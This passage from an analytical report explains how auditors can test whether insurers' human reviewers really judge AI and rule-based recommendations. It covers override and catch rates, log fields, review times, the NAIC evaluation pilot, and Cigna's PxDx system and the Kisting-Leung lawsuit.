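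The insurers' case is stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. If physicians previously examined all 1,000 requests, routing spares 800 patients a wait and the risk of denial, while the other 200 still get the physician review they would have had anyway. A qualified person still decides every denial. Most of the US laws described above permit this arrangement.

That defense assumes physicians treat the 200 cases as they would have without the software. If knowing the software withheld its approval leads them to deny 70 instead of 60, ten patients are worse off. The defense also assumes the insurer keeps the same list of services that need authorization. Automation makes each review cheaper, so an insurer could afford to require more of them. At CVS, post-acute requests subject to prior authorization rose 57.5% over the period the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed,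 while enrollment grew by roughly 40%. The increase may not have come from software, but it shows that the pool of cases wasn't fixed.

The same inquiry found that a routing model's purpose matters. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" for inpatient admissions and found that it jeopardized profits by approving too many cases the company felt should be denied. In testing, the rate of what CVS called "Mistake" approvals was ten times higher for post-acute care than for acute hospital admissions. These were mistakes by CVS's own standard, and an independent physician might have approved some of those requests. A suggestion in another CVS program was to concentrate on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". If a model used to find such requests learns from past denials, it will direct scrutiny towards the kinds of patients the company used to refuse, whether or not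 the refusals were right.

Critics therefore want regulators to examine approval software too. The Senate staff warned that even when insurers use predictive technology only to approve requests, nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp its recommendations. The staff recommended that CMS expand its rules for the committees that oversee insurers' reviews, so that the technology doesn't unduly influence human reviewers.

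The critics' evidence doesn't show that routing usually harms patients, and delays for the 800 would be a real drawback of ending it. In a walkthrough, the auditor should obtain the approval threshold, the goal the developers gave the model, and the name of whoever approved each change to either. The auditor should sample cases from both streams. A pair of similar requests that went to different streams is especially useful, because the auditor can trace what separated them.

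### Two tools that left the decision to clinicians

The Senate inquiry also describes tools that were supposed to help a reviewer without making the decision. In April 2021 an internal UnitedHealthcare committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which pointed clinicians to evidence relevant to a request. It was separate from the auto authorization model the company tested the same year. The committee heard that a doctor or nurse still had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable", and that in testing the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. The company described the tool internally as never a valid ground for a decision.

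Such a rule controls what a clinician may cite. Suppose the tool highlights a therapist's note that a patient can walk 50 meters but misses a nurse's note that the patient fell twice that week. A clinician who reads only the highlighted passage and denies further care will cite the therapist's note, and the file will comply with the rule. The six to ten minutes are also ambiguous, because clinicians could have used that time to search for the right page or to read the others.

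In a walkthrough, the auditor can check whether the full record opens beside the passages the tool highlights, whether the system logs that a clinician opened it, and whether the tool finds evidence for approval as readily as evidence against it. It would help to include a request in which the tool missed the decisive page. The NAIC would class such a tool as "support", so an examiner might never review it.

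At CVS, reviewers could see the AI's notes, but CVS said it did not direct them to use these. A reviewer who sees a note before deciding may be influenced by it without any instruction, and may not be able to say afterwards whether it mattered. The auditor would therefore check when the notes appear. CVS's statement gives little assurance if they are on the screen from the start, but they can't have affected the decision if they become visible only after the reviewer has recorded it. An insurer that doesn't want reviewers to use such notes could hide them, although other staff, such as those who plan a patient's discharge, may need them.

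### The NAIC's questions for examiners

Some of these questions appear in the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It has four optional exhibits that examiners can adapt. In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems by business area, such as underwriting, claims or prior authorization. Exhibit B covers governance, Exhibit C collects details of each high-risk model, and Exhibit D covers the data that models use.

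Twelve states, including California, Florida and Wisconsin, piloted the tool from March to September 2026. Their inquiries covered property, casualty, life and health insurance, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Some states added the questions to examinations already planned, while others sent a separate questionnaire. The pilot's main aims, as stated in the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), were to learn whether the questions helped insurers explain their governance and helped regulators understand it. The pilot tested the questionnaire, so nobody should expect it to show how often insurers' human review was real.

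Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticized the project before it began. Besides the dispute over scope described earlier, insurers objected to duplicated requests and to wording that might create new obligations. The regulators added a statement that the governance questions do not create new requirements.

Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* appeared on August 31, 2026, before the pilot had finished, and improved the treatment of human involvement. Under new guidance listed in its summary of changes, insurers describing systems that directly affect consumers should state whether there is a human in the loop, whether volumes are high, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. The staffing question may be the most revealing, because an insurer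 that halves its reviewers while the number of files stays the same has either removed a lot of unnecessary work or left each reviewer with much less time per file.

Examiners could use either a narrative form of Exhibit B or a checklist, but only the narrative form included the question about a human in the loop. In Exhibit C, insurers had to classify each high-risk model as automating, augmenting or supporting decisions, but they set the criteria for high risk themselves. An insurer that rated its claim summarizer as low risk would not have had to classify it there.

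The NAIC's industry surveys have used the same three levels of human involvement, but the adoption figures given earlier don't separate them. A more informative finding from the health survey is that far more insurers were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests than to deny them. But this is a count of companies, not decisions, and it could group an insurer whose software proposes denials to a physician with one that was only considering using AI for denials.

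Version 7.0, released in November, went further by having examiners consider whether the reviewer is qualified to evaluate the tool's performance and whether the insurer can show that its review process works, for instance through override and escalation rates. Examiners would also request documents alongside their questions, so that they wouldn't have to rely on management's description alone. The Legal 500 reports that the working group declined to adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed. It left examiners to decide from existing handbooks when an insurer's answer needs corroboration, so two examiners could accept quite different proof of the same claim.

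Industry groups won some changes in that draft, including the removal of a question about whether models are tested for proxy relationships, in which a seemingly neutral factor stands in for another characteristic. They failed to get questions about general-purpose AI assistants removed, which they feared would cover routine office software. The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of November 14–17, but published accounts had not made the outcome clear by early December. The pilot's public papers describe revisions to the questions but not insurers' answers.

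### Access and independence

A state examiner has the best access of anyone outside the company. Each pilot state chose which insurers to approach, and Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide for insurers, warned that participation could be mandatory. Regulators relied on their examination powers to keep the responses confidential. Confidentiality makes insurers more willing to hand over settings and contracts, but it also means a policyholder usually can't learn what the examiner found.

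The exhibits mostly collect descriptions and records, and an examiner who only reads them has not tried to overrule the AI. An examiner who wants a walkthrough of the live system should ask for the full case list, an ordinary reviewer's login and time with reviewers when their managers aren't present. If a vendor runs the software, the examiner may also need the vendor's cooperation, which the insurer can promise only if its contract provides for it.

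Insurers can commission their own audits, which are often quicker and more technical. Regulators are still learning, and one purpose of the pilot was to identify what further training they need. But the people who built the tool or designed the workflow shouldn't test it. Version 7.0 includes a question about whether validation is independent from development. Validation usually concerns the model's accuracy, though, so an independent validator may never have watched an adjuster use it. If the insurer hires an outside firm, the fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the firm should choose the cases and be free to give the regulator an unedited report.

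Even very broad access to documents may not show whether an insurer's AI advises or decides. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. Humana's papers often used "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", and an August 2020 policy noted that certain third parties might use artificial intelligence in services for the company. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017. Yet the subcommittee reported that its evidence so far did not indicate the extent to which Humana might be using automation or predictive technology to deny requests. Policies and presentations record how a company intends its process to work, so an auditor who wants to learn what reviewers did with the AI's output needs the records that the system creates as they work.

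## Acceptance and override rates

The most useful of these records is a log of every recommendation the AI makes. An auditor can use it to count how often reviewers follow or override the AI. These counts are easy to produce but also easy to misread, because a reviewer may have good reasons for following the AI or bad reasons for overriding it.

### What the log has to record

An auditor can't make either count if the system stores only the final decision and the reviewer's name. The auditor needs at least the ten fields below. The example entries are for the kitchen claim and assume that the pipe burst suddenly and that the claim went to Brandt, the adjuster who reads the file only when there is no recommendation.

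| Field | Example entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 2217, water damage, $4,000 | To find the file and similar claims |
| Model version | 3.2 | An update can change how often the software is wrong |
| Recommendation | Deny, "old staining" | To compare it with the decision |
| When the reviewer first saw it | May 6, 10:02 | To establish what the reviewer did before seeing it |
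| Reviewer's view before seeing it, if recorded | Pay | To see whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind |
| Final decision | Deny | To count acceptances and overrides |
| Reason | "Long-term seepage" | To check it against the file |
| Reviewer | Brandt | To compare reviewers |
| Time stamps | File opened 9:50, decision 10:04 | To put events in order |
| Later changes | Supervisor paid the claim on May 20 | To find decisions that did not stand |

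The reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation is the most informative field, though few logs are likely to include it. Here Brandt meant to pay the claim, then saw the recommendation and denied it. Without this field, the entry would look like ordinary agreement. In the earlier notation, the field records D(x,a) when there is no recommendation, which an auditor would otherwise have to infer.

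*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that reviewers always record their own judgment before they see the machine's. It cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this order reduced over-reliance. That is a good reason to adopt the practice, but the practice complicates an audit. If an insurer adds the step only for the month of the audit, the auditor will measure a more careful process than the usual one. Staff in a hurry may also enter a token answer and wait for the software's.

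The log should keep every version of an entry. Suppose an adjuster doubts a recommendation to deny a claim, adds the plumber's report and runs the software again, and it now recommends payment. If the system overwrites the old recommendation, the log will show that the adjuster agreed with the AI, even though the adjuster changed the outcome. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* adds that an insurer should know what information the system and the reviewer each had. For a tool that writes summaries, this means saving the summary as the reviewer saw it.

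The log also has to distinguish cases that a reviewer considered and accepted from cases that went through without review. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, argues that without this distinction, an auditor can't tell well-placed trust from rubber-stamping. If a team leader can select 50 claims and accept all the recommendations with one click, the log should mark those 50 as a batch.

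### Calculating the rates

Suppose that in one year reviewers receive N recommendations to deny and override O of them. Of the N recommendations, W are wrong, and reviewers correct C of those. Then:

- acceptance rate = (N − O) / N
- override rate = O / N = 1 − acceptance rate
- catch rate = C / W

The auditor should calculate all three rates again for recommendations to approve, because reviewers may overrule the software mostly in one direction. If the software recommends approving 9,000 claims and denying 1,000, and reviewers change 500 of the approvals to denials but overturn none of the denials, the insurer can still report an overall override rate of 5%.

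Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* defines a low-side override in lending as one that treats the applicant more favorably than the algorithm did, and a high-side override as one that treats the applicant less favorably. Paying the kitchen claim against the software's advice would be a low-side override.

When the software's output is a number, it can be unclear whether a reviewer overrode it. For example, the software may predict a 14-day nursing home stay and the insurer ends coverage on day 15, or it may value a damaged car at $9,000 and the adjuster pays $8,900. The auditor should decide how large a difference counts as an override before looking at the data, because that choice can greatly change the override rate.

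Acceptance and override rates should exclude claims that software approves automatically and changes that company policy forces, such as paying all small claims after a hurricane. No one reviews the automatic approvals, so including them inflates the acceptance rate. The forced changes don't reflect the reviewer's judgment, so counting them as overrides makes reviewers look more independent than they are.

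### Two firms with the same override rate

Two hypothetical insurers each receive 10,000 recommendations to deny from their software, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers at each insurer override 200. Reviewers at firm A usually recognize errors, while those at firm B override recommendations at random.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 160 | 4 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 40 | 196 |
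| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 2% |
| Customers wrongly denied after review | 40 | 196 |
| Claims wrongly paid after review | 40 | 196 |

Without reviewers, each firm would have made 200 wrong decisions. Firm A's reviewers reduce this to 80, while firm B's increase it to 392. At firm B, 98% of the claims that the software wrongly recommends denying stay denied, so its use is close to determinative for those customers. Yet both firms could truthfully tell a regulator that their staff overruled the AI 200 times.

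So an override rate means little without an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. With that estimate, an auditor can calculate the maximum share of errors that reviewers could be catching. Reviewers can't correct more wrong recommendations than they override in total, so their catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If software is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers override it 1% of the time, they catch at most a quarter of its errors, and only if every override is right. Even an exact error rate wouldn't distinguish firms A and B, because it is 2% at both and the maximum is 100%, so any catch rate is possible at either firm.

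The auditor also needs to know which individual recommendations were wrong, at least in a sample. Independent experts can re-review real cases, or the auditor can plant test cases with known answers. In a random sample of 500 accepted denials from each firm, the experts would find about two wrong ones at firm A and ten at firm B.

Checking only the overrides takes less work but is not enough. *Adoption Telemetry* reports that organizational behavior researchers have settled on override rate and override accuracy as core indicators of well-placed trust. Override accuracy is the share of overrides that were right. In the table it equals the catch rate only because each firm has as many overrides as errors. If a third firm's reviewers overrode only ten recommendations, all ten of which were wrong, their override accuracy would be 100% and their catch rate 5%.

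The estimate also has to be independent of the reviewers' own decisions. An insurer might measure its software's accuracy by how often the final decision matched the recommendation. If reviewers accept 98% of recommendations, the measured accuracy will be 98%, however many mistakes they missed. Decisions from before the insurer adopted AI aren't a reliable standard either. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites evidence that both people and older, non-AI algorithms get many claims decisions wrong.

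### Published rates

No insurer appears to publish how often its staff override its AI, and state examiners keep insurers' disclosures confidential. The available figures come from policing, job centers and hospitals, where the tools and stakes differ from those in insurance.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Officers kept the software's score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in an external audit of the system (Eticas, 2024). Officials gave about the same figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024).

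In Poland, job centers used a scoring system from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. The government presented the score as advice and left the final choice to clerks. Clerks overrode the score in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The government decided to end the system by December 2019, after criticism from auditors and a ruling by the constitutional court.

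The pattern in hospitals is very different. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of software medication alerts, depending on the study. *Learning from Disagreement* argues that each override is valuable information, because an expert has weighed the recommendation against a particular patient and chosen otherwise, whereas readers usually take such rates as a sign of bad alerts and tired clinicians. The argument holds when the clinician did the weighing, but a clinician who dismisses alerts by habit leaves the same entry in the log, so even an override rate of 96% doesn't establish that anyone reviewed the recommendations.

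VioGén is the only one of these systems with published figures on errors. About 8% of women whom the software scored at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two scores. That is alarming beside an acceptance rate of 95%, but a killing doesn't prove that a low score was wrong. Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of the 55 scores a careful officer should have raised, so they don't give a catch rate. Eticas's figures place between 87% and 94% of active cases in the two lowest categories in each year from 2015 to 2021, so the women who were killed had low scores less often than the rest. The score therefore seems to have carried some information. Police also protect women with higher scores more closely, which may have prevented some deaths in that group. Spain announced a major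 overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so the figures describe the older system.

Fraud scores and life insurance risk scores raise the same difficulty. A fraud score of 70% isn't wrong just because one driver turns out to be honest. The auditor has to define an error before calculating a catch rate. An error could be, for example, a case in which the evidence already in the file should have led a competent investigator to drop the inquiry.

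### Patterns that still count as evidence

An auditor who doesn't yet know which recommendations were wrong can still learn a good deal from the log.

The clearest warning is a reviewer who never overrides the software when other evidence shows that it makes mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that such a reviewer isn't reviewing at all, whatever the documented process. Whether that is fair depends on the software's error rate and the number of cases reviewed. If the software is wrong in 0.1% of cases, there is about a 74% chance that 300 cases contain no errors, which would leave a perfect reviewer nothing to correct. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would expect to override six of the 300, and the chance of finding nothing to override is about 0.2%.

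With a complete log, the auditor can count overrides. When the recommendations are recorded only in individual files, someone has to read a sample, and a sample with no overrides doesn't prove that there were none elsewhere. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the override rate in that case. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no overrides in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So an auditor who samples 300 cases and finds no overrides can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If independent checks have put the software's error rate at 2%, reviewers can be catching at most about half of its errors. The rule assumes a random sample, so 300 files from one adjuster can't be used to estimate how often the adjuster's colleagues override the software.

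Overrides that all go one way are another warning sign, especially if the software errs in both directions. Sometimes the system only allows overrides in one direction. Eticas found that Spanish officers could raise a VioGén score but not lower it, which may be a sensible precaution when a low score could leave a woman unprotected. At an insurer, the auditor should already have found any such difference in permissions during the walkthrough. If the permissions are equal and the overrides still all go towards denial, the cause is more likely to be training, targets or habit.

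An average override rate can hide large differences between reviewers. AlgorithmWatch found that in many Polish job centers the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its output was one part of a broader assessment. BankersOnline, a trade site for bankers, advises lenders to check overrides by branch and by loan officer. An insurer should do the same by adjuster or physician. The comparison is fair only if reviewers receive similar cases, and senior staff often get the difficult ones. Small caseloads also mislead, since a reviewer with a true override rate of 2% has a 36% chance of recording no overrides in 50 cases. But if two adjusters each handle 1,000 similar claims and one overrides 60 recommendations while the other overrides none, chance isn't a plausible explanation.

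The auditor should also compare override rates in busy and quiet periods. If the same adjusters override 4% of recommendations in quiet weeks and 1% in busy ones, on similar claims, they are probably accepting some recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, since a long queue doesn't make the software more accurate. The claims must be similar because an insurer may receive thousands of simple roof claims after a hailstorm, and its override rate could fall for that reason alone. Eticas cites observations that Spanish officers relied more on the automated score when the Covid-19 pandemic added to their work. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding people accountable for AI systems, reports repeated warnings in the research that review declines into formal sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. It also notes that independent evaluations of human oversight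 have mostly taken place under simulated conditions, which makes real logs more valuable.

Growth in the number of AI decisions can weaken review without changing the override rate. Insurance Thought Leadership describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. The share of decisions the insurer checks falls from 10% to 5%. If reviewers override 3% of the decisions they check, that rate can stay at 3% while the share nobody checks rises. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of unreviewed decisions along with the override rate.

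### Where the log misleads

Easy cases push the acceptance rate up. If firm A started using its software on another 40,000 denials that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as claims on policies that had already expired, its 200 overrides would fall from 2% of the total to 0.4%, even though its reviewers were just as careful as before. The auditor can limit this effect by calculating rates separately for each type of claim, or only for cases in which the software's confidence was low.

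The opposite problem arises when staff depart from the AI without recording it. In interviews reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), staff at Polish job centers described fitting people's lives into the fixed answers that fed the score. One chose "too much competition" as the obstacle to work when she suspected that the real problem was not having a registered address. Staff also said they made sure homeless people were placed in the group furthest from the labor market, whatever the automated score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) later found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The official override rate of under 1% therefore understated how much staff influenced the results.

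An insurance adjuster could change the cause of loss from "leak" to "burst pipe" and rerun the software until it recommended payment. The log would then show that the adjuster agreed with the software. To find such cases, the auditor can look for entries in which someone edited the inputs after seeing a recommendation. These edits are evidence of human influence, but not necessarily of good judgment. They are harder to supervise than an open override, and an adjuster could use them just as easily to get a claim denied.

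Written reasons don't prove that a reviewer thought about the claim, since staff may pick them from a menu or let software draft them. The log should record who or what drafted the text. Many claims fail for the same reason, so standard wording alone isn't suspicious. A reason is suspicious if it repeats the AI's explanation word for word or cites a fact that isn't in the file. Even reading the AI's explanation carefully may not protect a reviewer from accepting a wrong recommendation. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

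*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) supports the earlier suggestion that reviewers give a reason for either choice, and also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Wrongful denials that reviewers accepted will be among these cases, but most audits would naturally start with the overrides, because there are fewer of them and they look more interesting.

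### When the rate becomes a target

Requiring reviewers to override a minimum share of recommendations would be a mistake, even for an insurer under pressure to prove that they are independent. A reviewer with a 2% target can meet it by reversing every fiftieth recommendation, which would produce the results of firm B. A more cautious reviewer might reverse only denials of small claims, such as $80 windshield claims, and leave denials of $40,000 claims alone. The auditor can look for signs of this, such as overrides that cluster in the last days of the month or on the smallest claims, or reviewers whose rates all sit just above the target. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

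Banks, by contrast, have long faced pressure to limit overrides. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tells its examiners to expect considerable caution with overrides when a credit scoring system predicts losses well. Its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score. BankersOnline repeats a rumor that some examiners looked for possible discrimination when lenders overrode more than 10% of scores, but adds that no written procedure contained such a limit.

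The banks' concern also applies to insurance. An adjuster who can overrule the software can also favor some customers over others, and overrides make it harder to tell how well the software works. But a ceiling on overrides has the same defect as a minimum, because staff can meet it without exercising judgment. Reviewers who have reached their limit would have to accept the next wrong recommendation. Darapaneni and colleagues would instead make sure that overriding the AI doesn't hurt reviewers' careers, so the number of overrides would depend on the cases.

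Bank regulators also ask how the overrides turned out, which is a better question. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told the national banks it supervises to review reports on the performance of overrides. The FDIC's examiners assess how overrides affect the quality of a bank's loans. If a loan officer approves an applicant whose score is below the cutoff, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but it doesn't learn whether an applicant who scored above the cutoff and was refused by the officer would have repaid.

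Insurers can use this method for some decisions. A car insurer that accepts many drivers against its model's advice will have useful claims data on them within a few years, while a life insurer may have to wait decades. The method works poorly for claims and prior authorization, because paying a claim doesn't show whether the policy covered it, and a health insurer that refuses a treatment may never find out whether the patient needed it.

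## Time spent on each case

The time stamps in a log of overrides can sometimes show whether a reviewer read the file before accepting a recommendation, which the overrides alone can't show. Suppose a physician denies a treatment request nine seconds after opening it, and the request includes 12 pages of medical records. Nobody can read 12 pages in nine seconds, so the physician did not weigh those records. An auditor can conclude this without knowing whether the denial was correct or how often the software errs.

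A very short review time suggests that the physician did not judge the request independently, but a long one doesn't establish that they did. A physician who kept the request open for 20 minutes may have read every page, gone to lunch, or spent the time looking for reasons to support the software's answer.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | The longest the reviewer can have spent on the case in that system | The clock may keep running while the reviewer does something else |
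| Whether the reviewer opened the file | Whether the reviewer could have seen more than the summary | Some systems open the file automatically |
| Documents viewed | Whether the reviewer saw the decisive page | A reviewer who downloads the whole file leaves a single entry |
| Batch sign-off | How many decisions the reviewer made with one click | The reviewer may have studied the cases one by one beforehand |
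| Cases per hour | The most time a reviewer can have spent on an average case, even without screen records | Colleagues may have prepared the cases |

In the kitchen claim, the list of documents viewed is the most useful of these. An adjuster who never opened the plumber's report can't have weighed it, unless the summary repeated its contents.

If 50 denials carry the same sign-off time stamp, the auditor should search the log for earlier activity on each one. If there is none, nobody looked at those claims individually in that system.

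### Setting a minimum

An auditor can estimate how long a review should take by timing competent reviewers on a random sample of past cases. The reviewers work from the original files, without the AI's recommendation or summary, and record their decision, the evidence for it and the time they took. Another expert then checks the decisions, because a quick review that reached the wrong answer doesn't show that so little time is enough. Each type of case needs its own minimum review time, and the insurer's own productivity targets are a poor guide to it.

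The minimum time should be close to that of the fastest sound review. The median would be too strict, since half of the reviews in the sample were faster. Suppose the reviewers take a median of 14 minutes on water damage claims, and the fastest sound review takes four. The insurer's adjusters denied 1,000 such claims, 450 of them in under four minutes, including 200 in under 20 seconds. The adjusters can't have read the files in those 200 cases. The other 250 deserve a closer look, but some may be fine, because the adjuster was unusually quick or the software found the right page. The auditor can allow for the software's help by repeating the timing with its search function switched on and its recommendation hidden.

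People who know they are being timed may read more carefully than usual, which would make the minimum too high. Reading speed provides a rough check, since a 500-word plumber's report takes two minutes at 250 words a minute.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known dispute over review times concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the US health insurer Cigna adopted more than a decade ago. Figures on review times at life, car or home insurers don't seem to be public.

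Cigna listed certain tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. After a patient has had one of them, software compares the procedure code on the bill with the diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors.

In March 2023 the nonprofit news organization ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through the company's PxDx review system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

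The scorecard also gives the number of claims each doctor handled, which puts an upper limit on the average review time even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had 41 weekdays. If the director had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

PxDx also changed which claims Cigna paid. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed it, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim used to cost more than paying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that with PxDx it would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right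 to deny, so careful reviewers might have refused many of them too.

Cigna (2023) replied in July that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments to physicians. It said that PxDx applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, only after the patient had received treatment, and that denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of its claims. Cigna described the software as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". On its website, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that PxDx checks, and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match.

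The 94% figure describes how claims were routed. An auditor would want to know what happened to the other 6%, especially how often a medical director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay. Cigna's public statements don't include that number.

### The lawsuit in California

According to HealthLeaders, ProPublica's report led to a House committee inquiry and the Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage insurers described earlier. California's insurance department was also coordinating an investigation with other states, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

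Cigna members sued the insurer in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that Cigna left the decision to PxDx. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment and that claims from three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through it.

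*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, March 31, 2025) let part of the suit proceed. Cigna had argued that it kept its promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as alleged, could not oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a court must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the 1.2-second figure is right.

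The plaintiffs lost on other points. Drozd dismissed all six claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. Three plaintiffs also lost their other claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that Cigna had no such letter for these three, and they offered no contrary evidence. Patients challenging a review process must first show that it handled their claim, and often only the insurer has the records to prove it.

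In its formal response to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. This admission makes it harder to describe PxDx as only a payment tool.

The court has not yet made a finding on how long Cigna's doctors spent on these claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the lawyers were sharing depositions with a similar case in Connecticut. On October 30 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Under the schedule both sides proposed in August, Cigna's opposition is due on January 11, 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on March 15. The court had earlier set the trial for November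 30, 2027.

### A fixed rule and a predictive model

PxDx involves no machine learning, according to every public description of it. Cigna's denial that it is an algorithm is harder to accept, because "algorithm" ordinarily means any fixed procedure for computing a result, including matching two codes.

The audit question is whether the software advises or decides, even if it doesn't count as AI. The California rule that Drozd applied doesn't depend on that classification. But the NAIC's November 2026 draft exempts rule-based systems, so an examiner could skip a system like PxDx.

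The kind of software affects how long a sound review takes. If a policy covers chemical peels only for certain skin conditions and the bill lists none of them, a physician may need only five seconds to confirm the mismatch. A predictive model may have no simple rule to check, so the physician has to go back to the patient's records.

Confirming that two codes don't match adds little, because software rarely makes mistakes when it compares them. A fixed rule is more likely to fail because someone entered the wrong code or because its list of codes leaves out a circumstance that matters. Cigna reasonably answers that the treating physician can correct a wrong code, resubmit the claim and be paid, but that doesn't help a patient whose correct code isn't on the list.

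ProPublica reported the case of Nick van Terheyden, a patient with persistent bone pain. His doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim and then rejected his first appeal, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent physician read the records and found that the test had been medically necessary. The case shows that a patient's records can justify a test that an insurer denies by matching codes, though one case chosen by reporters can't show how often this happens.

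Cigna also defends fast reviews in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It says medical directors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies developed from the medical literature. Such policies are a good reason not to research vitamin D again for each claim, but the director could not have learned about van Terheyden's bone pain from them.

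### What an average of 1.2 seconds leaves open

An average can hide a few long reviews among many instant ones. Suppose Cigna's doctors spent 0.2 seconds, the speed the former doctor described, on each of 299,000 claims and five minutes on each of another 1,000. The average would still be about 1.2 seconds.

The average time limits how many cases could have been reviewed carefully. If the mean time is m, the share of cases that took at least t can't exceed m/t. With a mean of 1.2 seconds, at most 4% of the claims took 30 seconds or more, and at most 0.4% took five minutes or more.

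These limits hold only if the records captured all the reviewing. A doctor might have studied the claims in a spreadsheet before opening the sign-off screen, or a nurse might have read the files earlier. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials, and Cigna has relied on Muney's explanation of the system in court. But Cigna has called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them. An insurer that says the work happened elsewhere should be able to produce the spreadsheets, notes or timesheets.

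### Records that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about whether Cigna's medical directors looked at each claim at all. In the joint report, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. That list doesn't include the patient's medical record, so a log showing that nobody opened the records would fit both accounts.

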